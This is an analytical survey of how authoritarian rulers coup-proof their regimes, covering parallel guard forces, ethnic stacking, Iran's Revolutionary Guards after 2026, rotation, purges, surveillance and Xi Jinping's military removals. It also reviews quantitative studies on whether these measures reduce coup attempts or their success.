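| Iraq | 3 armoured, 3 mechanised and 12 infantry divisions | Republican Guard: 2 armoured, 3 mechanised and 1 infantry divisions. Special Republican Guard: 4 brigades. Special Forces: 2 brigades |
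| Syria | 6 armoured and 3 mechanised divisions | Republican Guard: 1 division. Special Forces: 1 division |

The Republican Guard had only a quarter of Iraq's divisions, but it had five of the eleven with tanks or armoured infantry. Syria's parallel forces were a smaller share of its total forces, but their two divisions were both next to Damascus.

### Family, tribe, sect and party

Separate commands keep units apart but do not make them loyal, so rulers also tie each unit to themselves in ways that give its officers little reason to trust the other units. The most common way is ethnic stacking, which means filling key units or posts with members of the ruler's own ethnic, religious or family group. Quinlivan observes that the regimes he studied required group membership only for posts that matter in a coup and let a wider range of people into the rest of the state.

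Even family ties do not always keep a ruler safe. Ibn Saud married into the tribes he defeated, which also let him monitor them. Saddam married two of his daughters to important officials, who later defected, returned and were murdered. Rifaat al-Assad was a threat because, as the president's brother, he could hope to inherit the regime, whereas an outsider usually has to overthrow it.

Tribes provide more men. The Saudi rulers paid a subsidy to loyal tribes through the National Guard, so that families could stay on their traditional land while their men served together. Iraq's Baath Party at first opposed tribalism, and in 1976 it banned public figures from using names that showed their tribe or home town, because so many of them came from Tikrit. But Saddam still used the party's files, which recorded every member's tribe, to put men he trusted in key positions and sideline others.

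In Syria, sect became the main tie between officers after two decades of power struggles among them. The French colonial administration had recruited officers from minorities, including Alawites, Druze, Ismailis, Christians and Kurds, and few from the Sunni majority. After independence, these groups formed alliances against one another in repeated coups. The Kurds lost power after 1954, the Sunnis after 1963, the Druze after their failed coup in the 1960s, and the Ismailis in 1969. By 1970, Alawites held nearly all the main posts. Groups that lose power in this way may attempt coups, which limits the protection stacking gives.

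Crimes committed for the ruler also tie men to him. Members of Iraq's security services knew they would face revenge if the regime fell. When Kurdish rebels captured a prison defended by about 300 secret policemen and guards, a journalist reported that none of the defenders survived. Plotters could hardly persuade such men that they would be safe under a new government. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem described in the previous section, and it helps the ruler.

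A shared sect or tribe makes each unit less likely to let a coup go ahead, but it also makes the units more alike, so an event that turns the community against the ruler may turn all of them at once. In Syria's 1984 standoff between Hafez al-Assad and his brother Rifaat, Alawites commanded the forces on both sides. Their sect set them apart from the rest of the country, but they chose between the brothers based on personal ties.

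### How many men a trusted group can supply

A ruler who trusts only his own group soon runs short of soldiers. Quinlivan measures how many men the group can provide for every 1,000 inhabitants of the country. An orderly population may need few security personnel; the United States had slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000 people. Imposing order during an internal conflict, as in Northern Ireland, may take as many as 20 per 1,000.

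Alawites made up 12 per cent of Syria's population, or 120 of every 1,000 people. Men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4 per cent of the population, and Quinlivan assumes the same proportion among Alawites. The most they could supply is therefore

1,000 × 0.12 × 0.114 = 13.7 men per 1,000 inhabitants.

This falls well short of 20, even if every Alawite man of that age serves full-time. Adding the men in their forties raises the figure to 18.4. If only one in three of the younger men served, which would still be a very heavy burden, the Alawites could supply about 4.6 per 1,000, enough to police a quiet country but not a rebellious one.

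The same calculation gives very different results for the other groups in his article.

| Group | Share of population | Men aged 20–39 as share of population | Most the group could supply per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Saud family, Saudi Arabia | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.3 |
| Saddam's tribe, the al-Bu Nasir, Iraq | 0.1% | 13.9% | 0.1 |
| Alawites, Syria | 12% | 11.4% | 13.7 |
| Sunni Arabs, Iraq | 20% | 13.9% | 27.8 |

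With Syria's age structure, a group would need to make up about 17.5 per cent of the population to reach 20 per 1,000. A ruling family or a single tribe can fill the top posts but is too small to police a country by itself.

Filling large military units from one community is a separate problem, because it depends on the community's absolute size. A division needs roughly 10,000 men in the lower ranks. With Iraq's age structure, a community must have more than 70,000 members to provide them, even if it gives up every man aged 20 to 39. If Iraq's population is rounded to 20 million, Saddam's tribe would have 20,000 members, including about 2,800 men of that age, less than a third of what a division needs. The Republican Guard's six divisions would take all the young men from a community of more than 430,000, which is why the Guard had to recruit beyond Tikrit when it expanded.

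Even a much bigger group runs out of men in a long war. Iraq's Sunni Arabs, at a fifth of the same 20 million people, would have about 556,000 men aged 20 to 39. The Popular Army alone may have had more men than that at its height. Quinlivan concludes that a state that needs a large field army has to recruit from nearly all its communities.

The calculation is rough, because it assumes that every member of the group is loyal and that the whole country needs policing at once. A ruler can also make a small group go further by giving its members the commands and letting others fill the ranks. *The Security-Force Ethnicity (SFE) Project* (Johnson and Thurber, 2020) therefore recorded the ethnicity of officers and ordinary soldiers separately for Middle Eastern armies from 1946 to 2013. But an army with Alawite officers and Sunni soldiers still depends on the soldiers' obedience, so ethnic stacking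 does not replace counterbalancing. The ruler can fill a few divisions around the capital with people he trusts, and he needs those divisions because he cannot fill the rest of the army that way.

### Iran's two armies

Iran's rulers built a counterweight to the army by recruiting for political commitment, which gave them a far larger pool of men than a clan or small sect would have. The Indian broadcaster Zee News (2026) explains that the leaders of the 1979 revolution did not trust the army they had inherited, so they founded the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps to be loyal to the new order. Its job is to defend the Islamic system, while the regular army defends the borders. The Guards also control the Basij, a volunteer militia that handles crowds and gathers information in the neighbourhoods. Unlike a palace guard, the Guards have their own navy and aerospace force.

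American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026 killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the Guards' commander, Mohammad Pakpour. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the leader, named Khamenei's son Mojtaba as his successor on 8 March. Anadolu's *Who are Iran's new wartime security and military leaders?* describes six senior military appointments that Mojtaba made or confirmed on 10 August. Ahmad Vahidi, who had led the Guards since Pakpour's death, formally became their commander, and Hossein Taeb, a former head of the Guards' intelligence organisation, took over the Basij. Ali Abdollahi, another Guards veteran, became chief of the General Staff, which coordinates both the army and the Guards. The only appointee from the regular army, Kioumars Heydari, became Abdollahi's deputy.

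The army and the Guards still had separate commanders that autumn. In September the army's chief, Amir Hatami, and the Guards' chief, Vahidi, promised to keep their forces united, according to the state broadcaster PressTV's *Iran’s Army, IRGC chiefs vow to maintain unbreakable unity* (2026). Vahidi still commanded the Guards on 20 November, when he addressed Basij students in Tehran (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026).

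Above them, however, the commands were moving closer together. In August, Khamenei decreed that Abdollahi should finish merging the General Staff with the Khatam al-Anbiya headquarters, which directs operations in wartime, according to Kayhan's *Defense Command Reinforced*. A single headquarters makes sense for a country at war, but it also reduces the army's independence from the Guards, since a Guards veteran runs it. Opposition activists told Hussein (2026), a reporter for the Arabic news site Alhurra, that the reorganisation had replaced dozens of army officers with former Guards. That claim needs better evidence, because the activists have an interest in describing the regime as frightened.

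Iran's army is in a similar position to the Saudi army. Its ground commander said that more than 50 of its combat and support units were on the borders, according to Tehran Times' *More than 50 Iranian army units deployed along borders, commander says*. The war is reason enough to put them there, but the deployment also keeps them away from Tehran. The division of tasks is incomplete, though. Fard (2026), in *Iran’s military reshuffle reflects the regime’s narrowing pool of trusted officials*, recalls that Heydari called the army's part in suppressing the November 2019 protests one of its "proud" missions.

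The Guards may also have chosen the ruler they protect. *The Militant Republic of Iran* (Sleiman, 2026) says that Vahidi, Taeb and two other men with Guards backgrounds reportedly pressured members of the Assembly of Experts to pick Mojtaba, and in some cases threatened them and their families. By early December Mojtaba had not appeared in public. The German scholar Reinhard Schulze estimates that informal power lies with six men, several of them from the Guards, who take the main decisions and use the leader's authority to legitimise them (as summarised in Digi24's *Cine conduce cu adevărat Iranul?*, 2026). Azizi (2026), in *Tehran Games*, instead sees Mojtaba consolidating power and credits him with the rise of Mohsen Rezaei, a former Guards commander who now runs the Supreme National Security Council.

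In both accounts, the ruler depends on the Guards, and he has little force to counter them with. The Basij is part of the Guards, so it cannot act as a counterweight. The regular army could in principle, but many of its units are stationed on the borders, and a Guards veteran heads the general staff above it.

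## Rotation, purges, split command and mutual surveillance

A ruler with a strong guard still has reason to fear his army, because the guard might lose to professional soldiers. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, argues that this is why regimes with large parallel forces, such as Iran's, usually take other precautions too. Those precautions work within the existing forces, by breaking up the relationships a plot depends on or removing the people who might lead one.

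### Moving commanders before they build a following

A commander who stays in one post gains followers. He promotes captains who then owe him their careers, and he learns which of his men would follow him in a coup and which would report him. Rotation moves officers to new posts at short intervals, so a commander leaves before he can use these ties, and his successor has to start again with men who owe him nothing.

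In Ethiopia, General Mengistu Neway took command of Emperor Haile Selassie's 8,000-man bodyguard in 1956. According to *Failed Coup of 1960*, an account on a website about Haile Selassie, Mengistu still held the post in December 1960, when he and his brother Germame tried to overthrow the emperor, who was abroad. Commanders loyal to the emperor defeated them.

A failed coup exposes the people who took part but not those who sympathised and waited. In *What Happens When Coups Fail?* (2022), Woldense argues that this is the ruler's main difficulty afterwards, because he cannot remove enemies he cannot identify. The paper traces the appointments of middle- and high-ranking Ethiopian officials over 34 years. After a failed coup in 1960, the emperor brought officials from the edges of the regime into its centre, more than he ever did before or later. The newcomers diluted any remaining opposition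 there without the emperor having to identify its members. He stayed in power until soldiers deposed him in 1974, but we cannot tell from a single case how much the appointments contributed.

Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) moved officials constantly. He appointed eight regional commissioners in January 1967, replaced five of them in August, and went on moving them at least once a year. He reshuffled his cabinet about 60 times. Ministers knew they would not keep a post for long but could come back. *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) describes a similar practice in Belarus, where Alexander Lukashenko had eight heads of the security police, the KGB, between 1994 and 2020. Only one retired, and the others became ambassadors, heads of state-owned companies, secretaries of the Security Council and, in one case, defence minister.

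Bausch (2018), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Inefficiencies*, modelled how leaders choose and rotate commanders and tested the model in laboratory experiments. People playing leaders were more likely to choose loyal commanders or rotate them when coups were possible. This suggests that rotation is a natural response to the danger, but does not show whether it works.

Baturo and Olar come closer to testing that. They followed the cabinets of 402 autocratic leaders in 109 countries from 1967 to 2020 and separated ministers who moved to another post from those who left for good. In a typical year a ruler moved about one in seven of his ministers and dismissed about the same share. The estimated chance that the ruler loses office within the year falls from 12 to 4 per cent as the share of ministers moved rises from its lowest to its highest value, but it increases from 6.5 to about 23.5 per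 cent as the share dismissed rises from its lowest to its highest value.

Their results on coup attempts are less favourable to rotation. Dismissing the whole cabinet, compared with dismissing nobody, is associated with a risk of an attempt about 4.5 percentage points higher, so dismissing a further quarter of the cabinet corresponds to an increase of roughly one point. Reshuffles have no statistically significant effect on attempts. Rulers who reshuffle last longer, but perhaps not because they face fewer coups.

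Baturo and Olar think reshuffling helps because it breaks up patronage networks and assures officials that they will keep some place in the regime, but they could not test either mechanism directly. Their data cover ministers, who do not give up command of troops when they move, so the results may not hold for colonels. Rotating colonels also has a drawback, because an officer who has served in six units knows people in all six and can use those acquaintances to recruit for a plot.

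### Keeping commanders apart

A commander whose men are loyal to him still needs other units to join a coup or stand aside. Rulers therefore also try to keep commanders from coordinating with one another. Talmadge finds several ways of doing this in Iraq for much of Saddam Hussein's rule, in Argentina under the military government of 1976 to 1983, and in the Soviet Union from 1937 to 1941.

Rulers restrict contact between officers of equal rank, since officers who meet to discuss military matters may also discuss the government. They keep exercises small, especially near the capital, because a plotter could use an exercise as cover for moving several armed units at once. Some also forbid training with live ammunition. Rulers centralise command, so that field officers need approval from headquarters even for small tactical decisions and a unit that moves without approval immediately looks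 suspicious. Some take personal control of important units outside the normal chain of command. Iraq's chief of staff said he did not know that the Republican Guard was invading Kuwait, and an officer with so little control over the Guard could hardly have used it in a coup.

Sudduth's review, drawing on Biddle and Zirkle among others, reports that Saddam restricted training and communication among his commanders. He also promoted officers mainly for loyalty and sometimes punished competent ones. Talmadge thinks this was deliberate, because an officer who wins battles also wins the loyalty of troops and colleagues, who might follow him against the ruler. She disagrees with Quinlivan, who counted technical competence as protection against coups. Both may be right about different officers, because skill makes cautious officers more aware of what could go wrong but gives ambitious ones a better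 chance of success.

Splitting command makes a plotter more dependent on people outside his own unit. Suppose a colonel wants to take his tank regiment to the palace. He commands the crews, but a separate supply service holds the ammunition, and only the ruler's office can authorise movement. To get ammunition and authorisation, he has to recruit someone in each of the other two organisations, and either of them may report him. If he moves without permission, he has only the ammunition he already holds, and everyone who sees his tanks knows that something is wrong.

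But centralisation is also dangerous, because officers who have learned to wait for orders from headquarters may obey those orders even when they come from plotters. This could partly explain why coups by ministers and chiefs of staff succeed so much more often than coups by other officers.

Bans on contact also hinder the ruler's defenders, who need to agree on a response and may hardly know one another. In Addis Ababa in 1960, coup plotters waited 24 hours for other branches of the military to join them, according to Military Wiki, a volunteer-written encyclopedia. Loyal officers used that time to agree on a response. They might have needed longer if the emperor had kept them strictly apart.

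### Watching the army, and watching the watchers

Every plotter has to trust the people he approaches, and surveillance makes this dangerous because any of them may be an informer. The danger deters plotters even when there are no informers, as long as officers believe there are.

Some regimes put political officers inside military units to report on the commanders. *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town* tests their effect in dictatorships from 1950 to 2010 and finds that they are very good at detecting plots but do little to resist a coup already under way. This fits their position, since a political officer can listen to conversations but usually commands no troops, so he can do the work of an informer but not that of a guard brigade.

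A ruler with a single intelligence service knows only what its chief tells him. In Ethiopia, the emperor's chief of security, Workneh Gebeyehu, was one of the leaders of the 1960 plot. The emperor's intelligence apparatus had still noticed possible trouble in the bodyguard before he left the country, but he was confident that the army would remain loyal. Military Wiki adds that a civilian official, Makonnen Habte-Wold, had uncovered the plot through his own intelligence network, though his warning did not prevent the attempt. Neither source is strong, but if they are right, Makonnen's network found a plot that the security chief was hiding, which is what a ruler wants from overlapping services.

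Rivalry between services produces more reports because silence is risky. If one service uncovers a plot that another missed, the second looks incompetent or complicit. Each therefore has a reason to report early, on thin evidence, and to accuse its rivals' friends. Suppose, for illustration, that an army has 1,000 officers, of whom 10 are plotting. Each service, working independently, has a 50 per cent chance of detecting any given plotter and a 2 per cent chance of wrongly accusing any given loyal officer.

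| Rule for acting on reports | Plotters accused, out of 10 | Loyal officers accused, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| One service | 5 | 20 |
| Three services, one report is enough | 9 | 58 |
| Three services, two must agree | 5 | 1 |

With three services the ruler hears about nearly all the plotters, but only about one accusation in eight is true, compared with one in five before. If competition makes each service less careful, so that it wrongly accuses 5 per cent of loyal officers, false accusations rise from 58 to 141.

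Requiring two services to agree removes almost all the false reports, but only while the services remain independent. If they use the same informers, or one rushes to confirm what the other has told the ruler, their agreement means little. The ruler also has to want accurate reports. Talmadge expects a "shoot the messenger" climate in armies whose rulers fear coups, with officers keeping unwelcome news from their superiors. A ruler who punishes people for bringing bad news and rewards them for finding traitors will get reports that understate his army's problems and exaggerate the threat of treason.

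Rulers also create new services less often than one might expect. *Guardians of the Regime* (Mehrl, Pfander and colleagues, 2025) studies when autocrats set up secret police, meaning agencies independent of the other security forces that combine intelligence work with violence against political opponents. Such agencies existed in less than a third of years of autocratic rule between 1950 and 2018. The study covers 120 autocracies from 1951 onwards and includes only 31 cases in which a ruler founded one.

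Mehrl and colleagues began with 44 possible predictors and used a statistical method that discards those that add little to the prediction. Foundings were more likely where protest was more widespread, where organised movements opposed the political system, where the country had international rivals, and where coups had succeeded in neighbouring countries. They were also more likely in richer states, in states with higher military spending, and under rulers who held more personal power. The method discarded domestic coup attempts and the presence of counterweights.

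Mehrl and colleagues conclude that rulers create secret police to prevent crises, mainly among people outside the regime, rather than to survive a crisis that has already begun. The data include only 31 foundings, so failing to find an effect is weak evidence that a factor does not matter. Of the factors that make a founding more likely in the main model, only military spending and personal power have estimates at least twice their standard error, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. The study's definition of secret police also excludes services that report to the military, which are often the ones that watch officers. The study therefore explains the founding of agencies that watch a ruler's opponents better than that of agencies that watch the army.

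### Removing officers

A purge removes officers from their posts because the ruler doubts their loyalty. Unlike rotation, it takes them out of the system altogether. Officers who resemble those purged also learn that they may be next, possibly while they can still act.

On 24 July 2023, President Bazoum of Niger decided at a cabinet meeting to dismiss the head of the presidential guard, General Tiani. Two days later, Tiani overthrew him. In August 1991, the head of the KGB and the Soviet prime minister learned that Gorbachev was about to replace them, and they joined the failed coup against him. In Angola in 1976, President Agostinho Neto dismissed his interior minister, Nito Alves, but the ruling party left Alves among its leaders for months. Alves used the time to find others who expected the same treatment. Six months after his dismissal he launched a coup, which failed only because Cuban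 troops intervened.

In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad, and named a successor. The generals who had served under Musharraf remained loyal to him, and the army refused to obey the new chief. Within 17 hours it had taken the key state buildings and arrested both Sharif and the new chief.

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that a ruler should purge his officers when they are temporarily weak, because purging them when they could easily overthrow him is a great risk. Many researchers have assumed instead that rulers purge when they feel most threatened.

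Sudduth's argument takes the form of a game with two periods. The ruler chooses how large a purge to carry out. Call its size s, with zero meaning no purge. The officers see what he is doing and can strike at once, with a chance of success p₁, or wait. If they wait, the purge takes effect and their chance in the second period is

p₂ / (1 + s),

where p₂ is what their chance would have been without a purge. They wait as long as this is at least as good as p₁. The largest purge they will tolerate is therefore

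s = p₂ / p₁ − 1.

Suppose the officers have a 20 per cent chance of succeeding in a coup today, but expect to recover and have a 50 per cent chance next year. They will tolerate a purge of size 0.5 / 0.2 − 1, or 1.5. That purge reduces next year's chance to 0.5 / 2.5, or 20 per cent, so the ruler has used their current weakness to prevent their recovery. If their chance today were already 50 per cent, they would tolerate no purge.

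The ruler gains because weaker officers will accept a smaller share of the country's resources. In the second period he offers them a share, and they accept if it is worth at least as much as they would expect to gain from a coup. If a successful coup would bring them 80 units out of 100, he has to offer 40 when their chance of success is 50 per cent but only 16 when it is 20 per cent. The purge saves him 24 units, so he carries it out if it costs him less than that.

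Sudduth argues that rulers are in a good position to purge just after they take power in a coup. Their success has shown that enough armed men support them, so an officer who dislikes the new ruler expects to find few allies. This advantage fades over time as people become less sure who still supports the ruler. In Sudan, Gaafar Nimeiry seized power in 1969 and a few months later dismissed three officers who had helped him. One of them, Major el Atta, later attempted a coup, but other officers refused to join him, and the regime executed him.

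To test the argument, Sudduth used news reports to record purges of officers and security ministers under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. A purge took place in 320 of the 3,200 years of rule observed. The results support the predictions that rulers who came to power by coup purge most at the start of their rule, and that purges become more likely as the current risk of a successful coup falls. The count includes only removals with a political motive, such as those of popular officers or critics of the ruler's policy. Outsiders often have to guess at that motive, so the data may miss some purges and include some ordinary dismissals.

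The main objection to the model is that it assumes both sides know exactly how strong the officers are. In the model, the ruler knows how large a purge the officers will tolerate, so he never provokes a coup by going too far. Sharif and Bazoum did not know this. The model also assumes that the officers' chance of success stays the same until the purge takes effect, which may be true of dismissals but not of mass arrests or executions. Sudduth replies that rulers rarely kill large numbers of officers, and that those who can have usually consolidated their power already.

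Evidence on whether purges protect rulers is mixed. Sudduth's review cites Roessler's finding that rulers in sub-Saharan Africa who excluded rivals and their ethnic groups faced fewer coup attempts, while Baturo and Olar found more attempts where rulers dismissed more ministers. The two studies measure different things. Excluding a whole group also removes many of the people a dismissed rival would turn to, while dismissing ministers one by one may leave their networks in place. Baturo and Olar also found that dismissals shortened a ruler's time in office, but not when they followed a failed coup. By then some of his enemies have revealed themselves, and others have seen that he can survive an attempt.

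### The removals in China

Xi Jinping, China's leader, has removed much of his high command. On 17 October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the Communist Party had expelled nine senior officers. They included Miao Hua, who had run the military's political work, and He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, through which the party controls the armed forces. On 24 January 2026 the ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the commission's senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its joint staff. By then, of the seven men who made up the commission after the party congress of October 2022, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the head of military discipline inspection, had not been removed or put under investigation.

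The ministry accused the nine officers of serious breaches of discipline and of crimes involving very large sums of money. In January the military's newspaper also accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of undermining the authority of Xi, the commission's chairman. Neither announcement mentioned a coup plot.

Xi's motive can only be inferred. He may have wanted to stop corruption, which can leave an army with bad equipment and bad officers. He may have feared that Zhang Youxia was becoming too powerful. Or he may have removed men he distrusted because he was confident they could not resist, which would fit Sudduth's argument. He may also have had more than one of these motives. Baturo and Olar note that rulers sometimes present a purge as a campaign against corruption, but the officers a ruler removes this way may still be corrupt.

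Talmadge gives a reason to be cautious about treating Xi's removals as coup-proofing. She expects well-established single-party states to be about as safe from coups as stable democracies, and her examples of armies whose practices seem to fit this include China's in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962. By January 2026 the removals had reached the top of the command, and the officers had made no visible attempt to stop them. This could mean that they were too weak to resist or that they had never considered a coup.

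## What the data show about coup attempts and their success

A single case like China's can be interpreted in several ways, so political scientists have also compared many countries over many years. De Bruin, who has the most detailed data on counterweights, found no evidence that they reduce the number of coup attempts, but she did find that attempts fail more often where the ruler has them. Other researchers have reached different conclusions, partly because they measure the division of forces differently.

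### Measuring how far a ruler has divided his forces

Counting a country's armed organisations can mislead because the count doesn't show their relative strength. *Coups and Conflict*, Powell's doctoral dissertation (2012), compares Togo with Kenya, which each had one paramilitary force able to fight on the ground. Togo's gendarmerie had 750 men, and its army was more than ten times as large. Kenya's General Service Unit was a quarter the size of the army, and some observers thought it could crush the army by itself.

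Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, used a measure that weights each force by its size. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the forces' shares of all personnel, the effective number of forces is

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …).

A country with a single force has an effective number of 1, and a country with two equal forces has 2. An army of 100,000 and a guard of 20,000 have shares of 5/6 and 1/6, so

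N = 1 / (25/36 + 1/36) = 36/26 = 1.38.

By the same formula Kenya comes to about 1.47 and Togo to 1.2 at most.

The effective number does not reflect who commands the forces. If a ruler has an army and a marine corps of 60,000 men each under the same chief of staff, the effective number is 2, but the chief of staff can order both against the palace. A ruler with an army of 100,000 and a separate guard of 20,000 in the capital is better protected, but his effective number is only 1.38. Splitting the guard into four rival units of 5,000, so that each can watch the others, raises it only to 1.43.

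The figures used in the formula are also unreliable. Most come from *The Military Balance*, a yearbook of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Powell points out that its early editions covered only states with at least 5,000 soldiers, which left out much of Africa, where many of the coups took place. An older measure by the political scientists Belkin and Schofer combines the number of rival forces with their size. It covers only 1966 to 1986, and three quarters of its values are interpolated between years with data.

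In *Mapping coercive institutions*, De Bruin (2021) presents a new dataset built to deal with these problems. It covers 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010 and records each force's command, staffing, equipment and deployment. Researchers can use these details to pick out the forces that might stop a coup. One indicator requires a force to be outside the regular chain of command and within 60 miles of the capital. The guard in the example would qualify, but the marine corps would not. A yes-or-no indicator leaves out the force's size, however, which the effective number includes.

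Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing: latent concept and measurement*, combines De Bruin's data with other signs of coup-proofing in a single index for 76 countries from 1965 to 2005. The index has 16 yes-or-no indicators. Eight concern security forces, such as a presidential guard or secret police, six record whether civilians or officers hold various cabinet posts, and two record purges of officers and cuts in military spending. Jin turns the answers into a score with item response theory, which examiners use to estimate a pupil's ability from questions of different difficulty.

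In this method, the chance that a country with score θ shows a particular indicator is

exp[α(θ + β)] / (1 + exp[α(θ + β)]).

A high β means that even countries with low scores usually show the indicator, and a high α means that the indicator distinguishes sharply between high and low scores. As an invented example, suppose α is 1 for both indicators, and β is 1 for militarised police and −1 for a counterweight near the capital. A country with a score of 0 has a 73 per cent chance of having militarised police and a 27 per cent chance of having the counterweight. At a score of 1, the chances are 88 and 50 per cent. Jin's actual estimates put the two indicators in the same order. Militarised police appear even in countries that do little coup-proofing, while counterweights near the capital are largely confined to countries that do a lot.

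The index measures more than how rulers divide their security forces, because six of its 16 indicators concern the cabinet. Military governments put officers in the ministries, so they score low almost by definition. Jin finds that military regimes have the lowest average score and monarchies the highest. Pakistan's score was far higher under civilian leaders such as Zulfikar Ali Bhutto and his daughter Benazir than under the generals Zia-ul-Haq and Musharraf. If high scores predict fewer coups, the reason may be civilian government as much as rival security forces.

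### The number of attempts

Powell's dissertation covers 151 countries from 1962 to 2008. He tested three measures of how divided a country's security forces were: the paramilitary share of all armed personnel, the effective number of forces, and Belkin and Schofer's older measure. None had a statistically significant effect on whether a country had a coup attempt in a given year.

Coup attempts were less likely in countries that spent more per soldier. The estimated yearly chance of an attempt was 3.3 per cent for a country at the 20th percentile of spending per soldier and 1.9 per cent for one at the 80th. A similar increase in armoured vehicles per soldier went with a 31 per cent fall in the chance of an attempt. Attempts against governments that spent more per soldier were also less likely to succeed. This does not fit the consensus that Sudduth reports, though she writes about total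 budgets rather than spending per soldier. Purges had no clear effect on attempts or on their success.

Powell's strongest predictor of a coup attempt was the time since the last one. A country that had an attempt a year earlier faced a 38 per cent chance of another. After five years without one the chance was 17 per cent, and after ten it was about 5 per cent.

Using data from 1975 to 1999, Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) argue in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* that division has a U-shaped effect on the risk of a coup attempt. The risk falls as the forces become more evenly divided, reaches its lowest point at about two equally strong organisations, and then rises again.

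Their explanation draws on research into collective action and polarisation. Two equal forces are as polarised as a military can be, since each knows that the other could fight it to a standstill. With four or five forces, several can combine against the rest, and no single force can prevent it. The simple formula given earlier for units with a shared cause has no such upturn, because in it any one unit can stop the coup. The U-shape is plausible if small units cannot stop a coup on their own.

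A ruler with one army and one smaller guard is always on the falling side of the U, where risk drops as the effective number of forces rises, because that number can exceed 2 only if there are at least three forces. Böhmelt and Pilster would advise him to enlarge the guard until it matches the army. They also offer a reason why Powell found no effect. If risk first falls and then rises, a straight line fitted to the data can be nearly flat, and Powell's estimate for the effective number of forces is very close to zero.

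Two other studies do find fewer attempts. Powell's article *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, also from 2012 but with data from 1961 to 2000, concludes that both dividing the military and giving it more resources deter coups. According to Jin, the evidence for this depends on the measure, because the presence of paramilitary forces lowers the chance of an attempt but the effective number of forces has no clear effect. The paramilitary result is not very secure, since Powell's dissertation from the same year found that the paramilitary share had no clear effect on attempts.

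Higher scores on Jin's own index also go with fewer attempts. Countries score from about −1.8 to 1.9, and each additional point goes with about 35 per cent lower odds of an attempt. When Jin compares each country only with itself in other years, the yearly chance of an attempt falls by 2.8 percentage points for each point on the index, compared with 1.6 when differences between countries are included. Stable countries having high scores therefore doesn't explain the whole effect. But the index counts a cut in military spending as more coup-proofing, while Powell finds fewer attempts where governments spend more on each soldier. Both may be right if countries can cut their armies and pay the remaining soldiers better, but "coup-proofing" then means nearly opposite things in the two studies.

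### Whether attempts succeed

Powell's dissertation provides stronger evidence that dividing the security forces protects rulers once a coup is under way. Greater division is associated with a lower chance that the coup succeeds on all three of his measures. Raising the paramilitary share from the 20th to the 80th percentile lowers the estimated chance by 31 per cent. The same change in Belkin and Schofer's measure lowers it from 69 to 36 per cent, and an increase in the effective number of forces lowers it from 77 to 22 per cent.

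These effects are large but imprecisely estimated. All three are significant only at the 10 per cent level, which means that if division made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong in up to one sample in ten. The usual threshold is one in twenty. The samples are small because they include only countries that had a coup attempt. Powell had 231 observations for the paramilitary share, 141 for the effective number of forces and 83 for Belkin and Schofer's measure.

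De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, used her new data to count forces outside the army's command. She reached the same two conclusions as Powell's dissertation: counterbalancing lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, but it is not associated with fewer attempts. Attempts are more common in the year after a new force is created. The agreement between two studies with different measures is better evidence than either study alone, although both rely on many of the same coups. De Bruin also considered whether strong armies might explain the result by both winning coups and prompting rulers to build counterweights. She found that military strength was only weakly correlated with coup success and with counterbalancing.

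Böhmelt and Pilster expected their U-shape to hold for both coup attempts and coup success, but they report strong support for it only for attempts. Some who later summarized their work, including Jin, nonetheless report that it holds for success too.

Jin finds that countries with high scores have fewer successful coups. This result concerns how likely a country is to have a successful coup in a given year, whereas Powell and De Bruin study how likely an attempt is to succeed once it has begun. The yearly likelihood can fall just because there are fewer attempts. Suppose there are four attempts in 100 country-years, and two succeed. If coup-proofing prevents one attempt in four and half of the rest still succeed, successful coups fall from 2 to 1.5, though plotters who go ahead have the same chance as before. Jin's result for successful coups also loses its statistical significance once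 the model includes democracy and income per head, while the result for attempts remains significant.

| Study | Data | Number of attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell, dissertation | 151 countries, 1962–2008 | No clear effect of division | Lower, but only at the 10 per cent level |
| *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* | Global, 1961–2000 | Lower where paramilitary forces exist | Lower where paramilitary forces exist |
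| Böhmelt and Pilster | 1975–1999 | U-shape, lowest at about two equal forces | No clear effect |
| De Bruin | State Security Forces data | No reduction | Lower |
| Jin | 76 countries, 1965–2005 | Lower | Fewer successful coups per year, but not once the model includes democracy and income |

A presidential guard can help a ruler even if it never defeats the plotters. Matthews found, in data from 1950 to 2017, that these guards tend to keep plotters from capturing the ruler, who can then wait in safety while other units decide which side to support.

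The definition of a coup attempt can also affect whether divided forces appear to deter coups or defeat them. Under Mobutu, Zaire divided its security forces less than the average country before 1975, but by 1980 it ranked in the top tenth. Metz, an analyst at the US Army War College, wrote in 1996 that Mobutu's rival forces had not prevented coup attempts but had kept them from succeeding. Powell objects that Metz counts plots that nobody put into action. On Powell's definition, which excludes such plots, the forces deterred coups.

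### What sixteen coup attempts reveal about resistance

Coup attempts fail more often where the ruler has a counterweight, but the statistics cannot show why. The plotters may have been unable to recruit officers in other forces, or those forces may have fought them. To find out, De Bruin examined sixteen attempts in detail, twelve that failed and four that succeeded. They include attempts against Daniel arap Moi in Kenya, King Hassan II in Morocco and Manuel Noriega in Panama.

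If counterweights work by blocking coordination, plotters should start with too few units, because they could not safely approach anyone outside their own service, and the attempt should fail for lack of support. If counterweights work through resistance, some force outside the army should move against the plotters, or the plotters should hold back because they expect it to. De Bruin found much more evidence of resistance, including the threat of it, than of blocked coordination.

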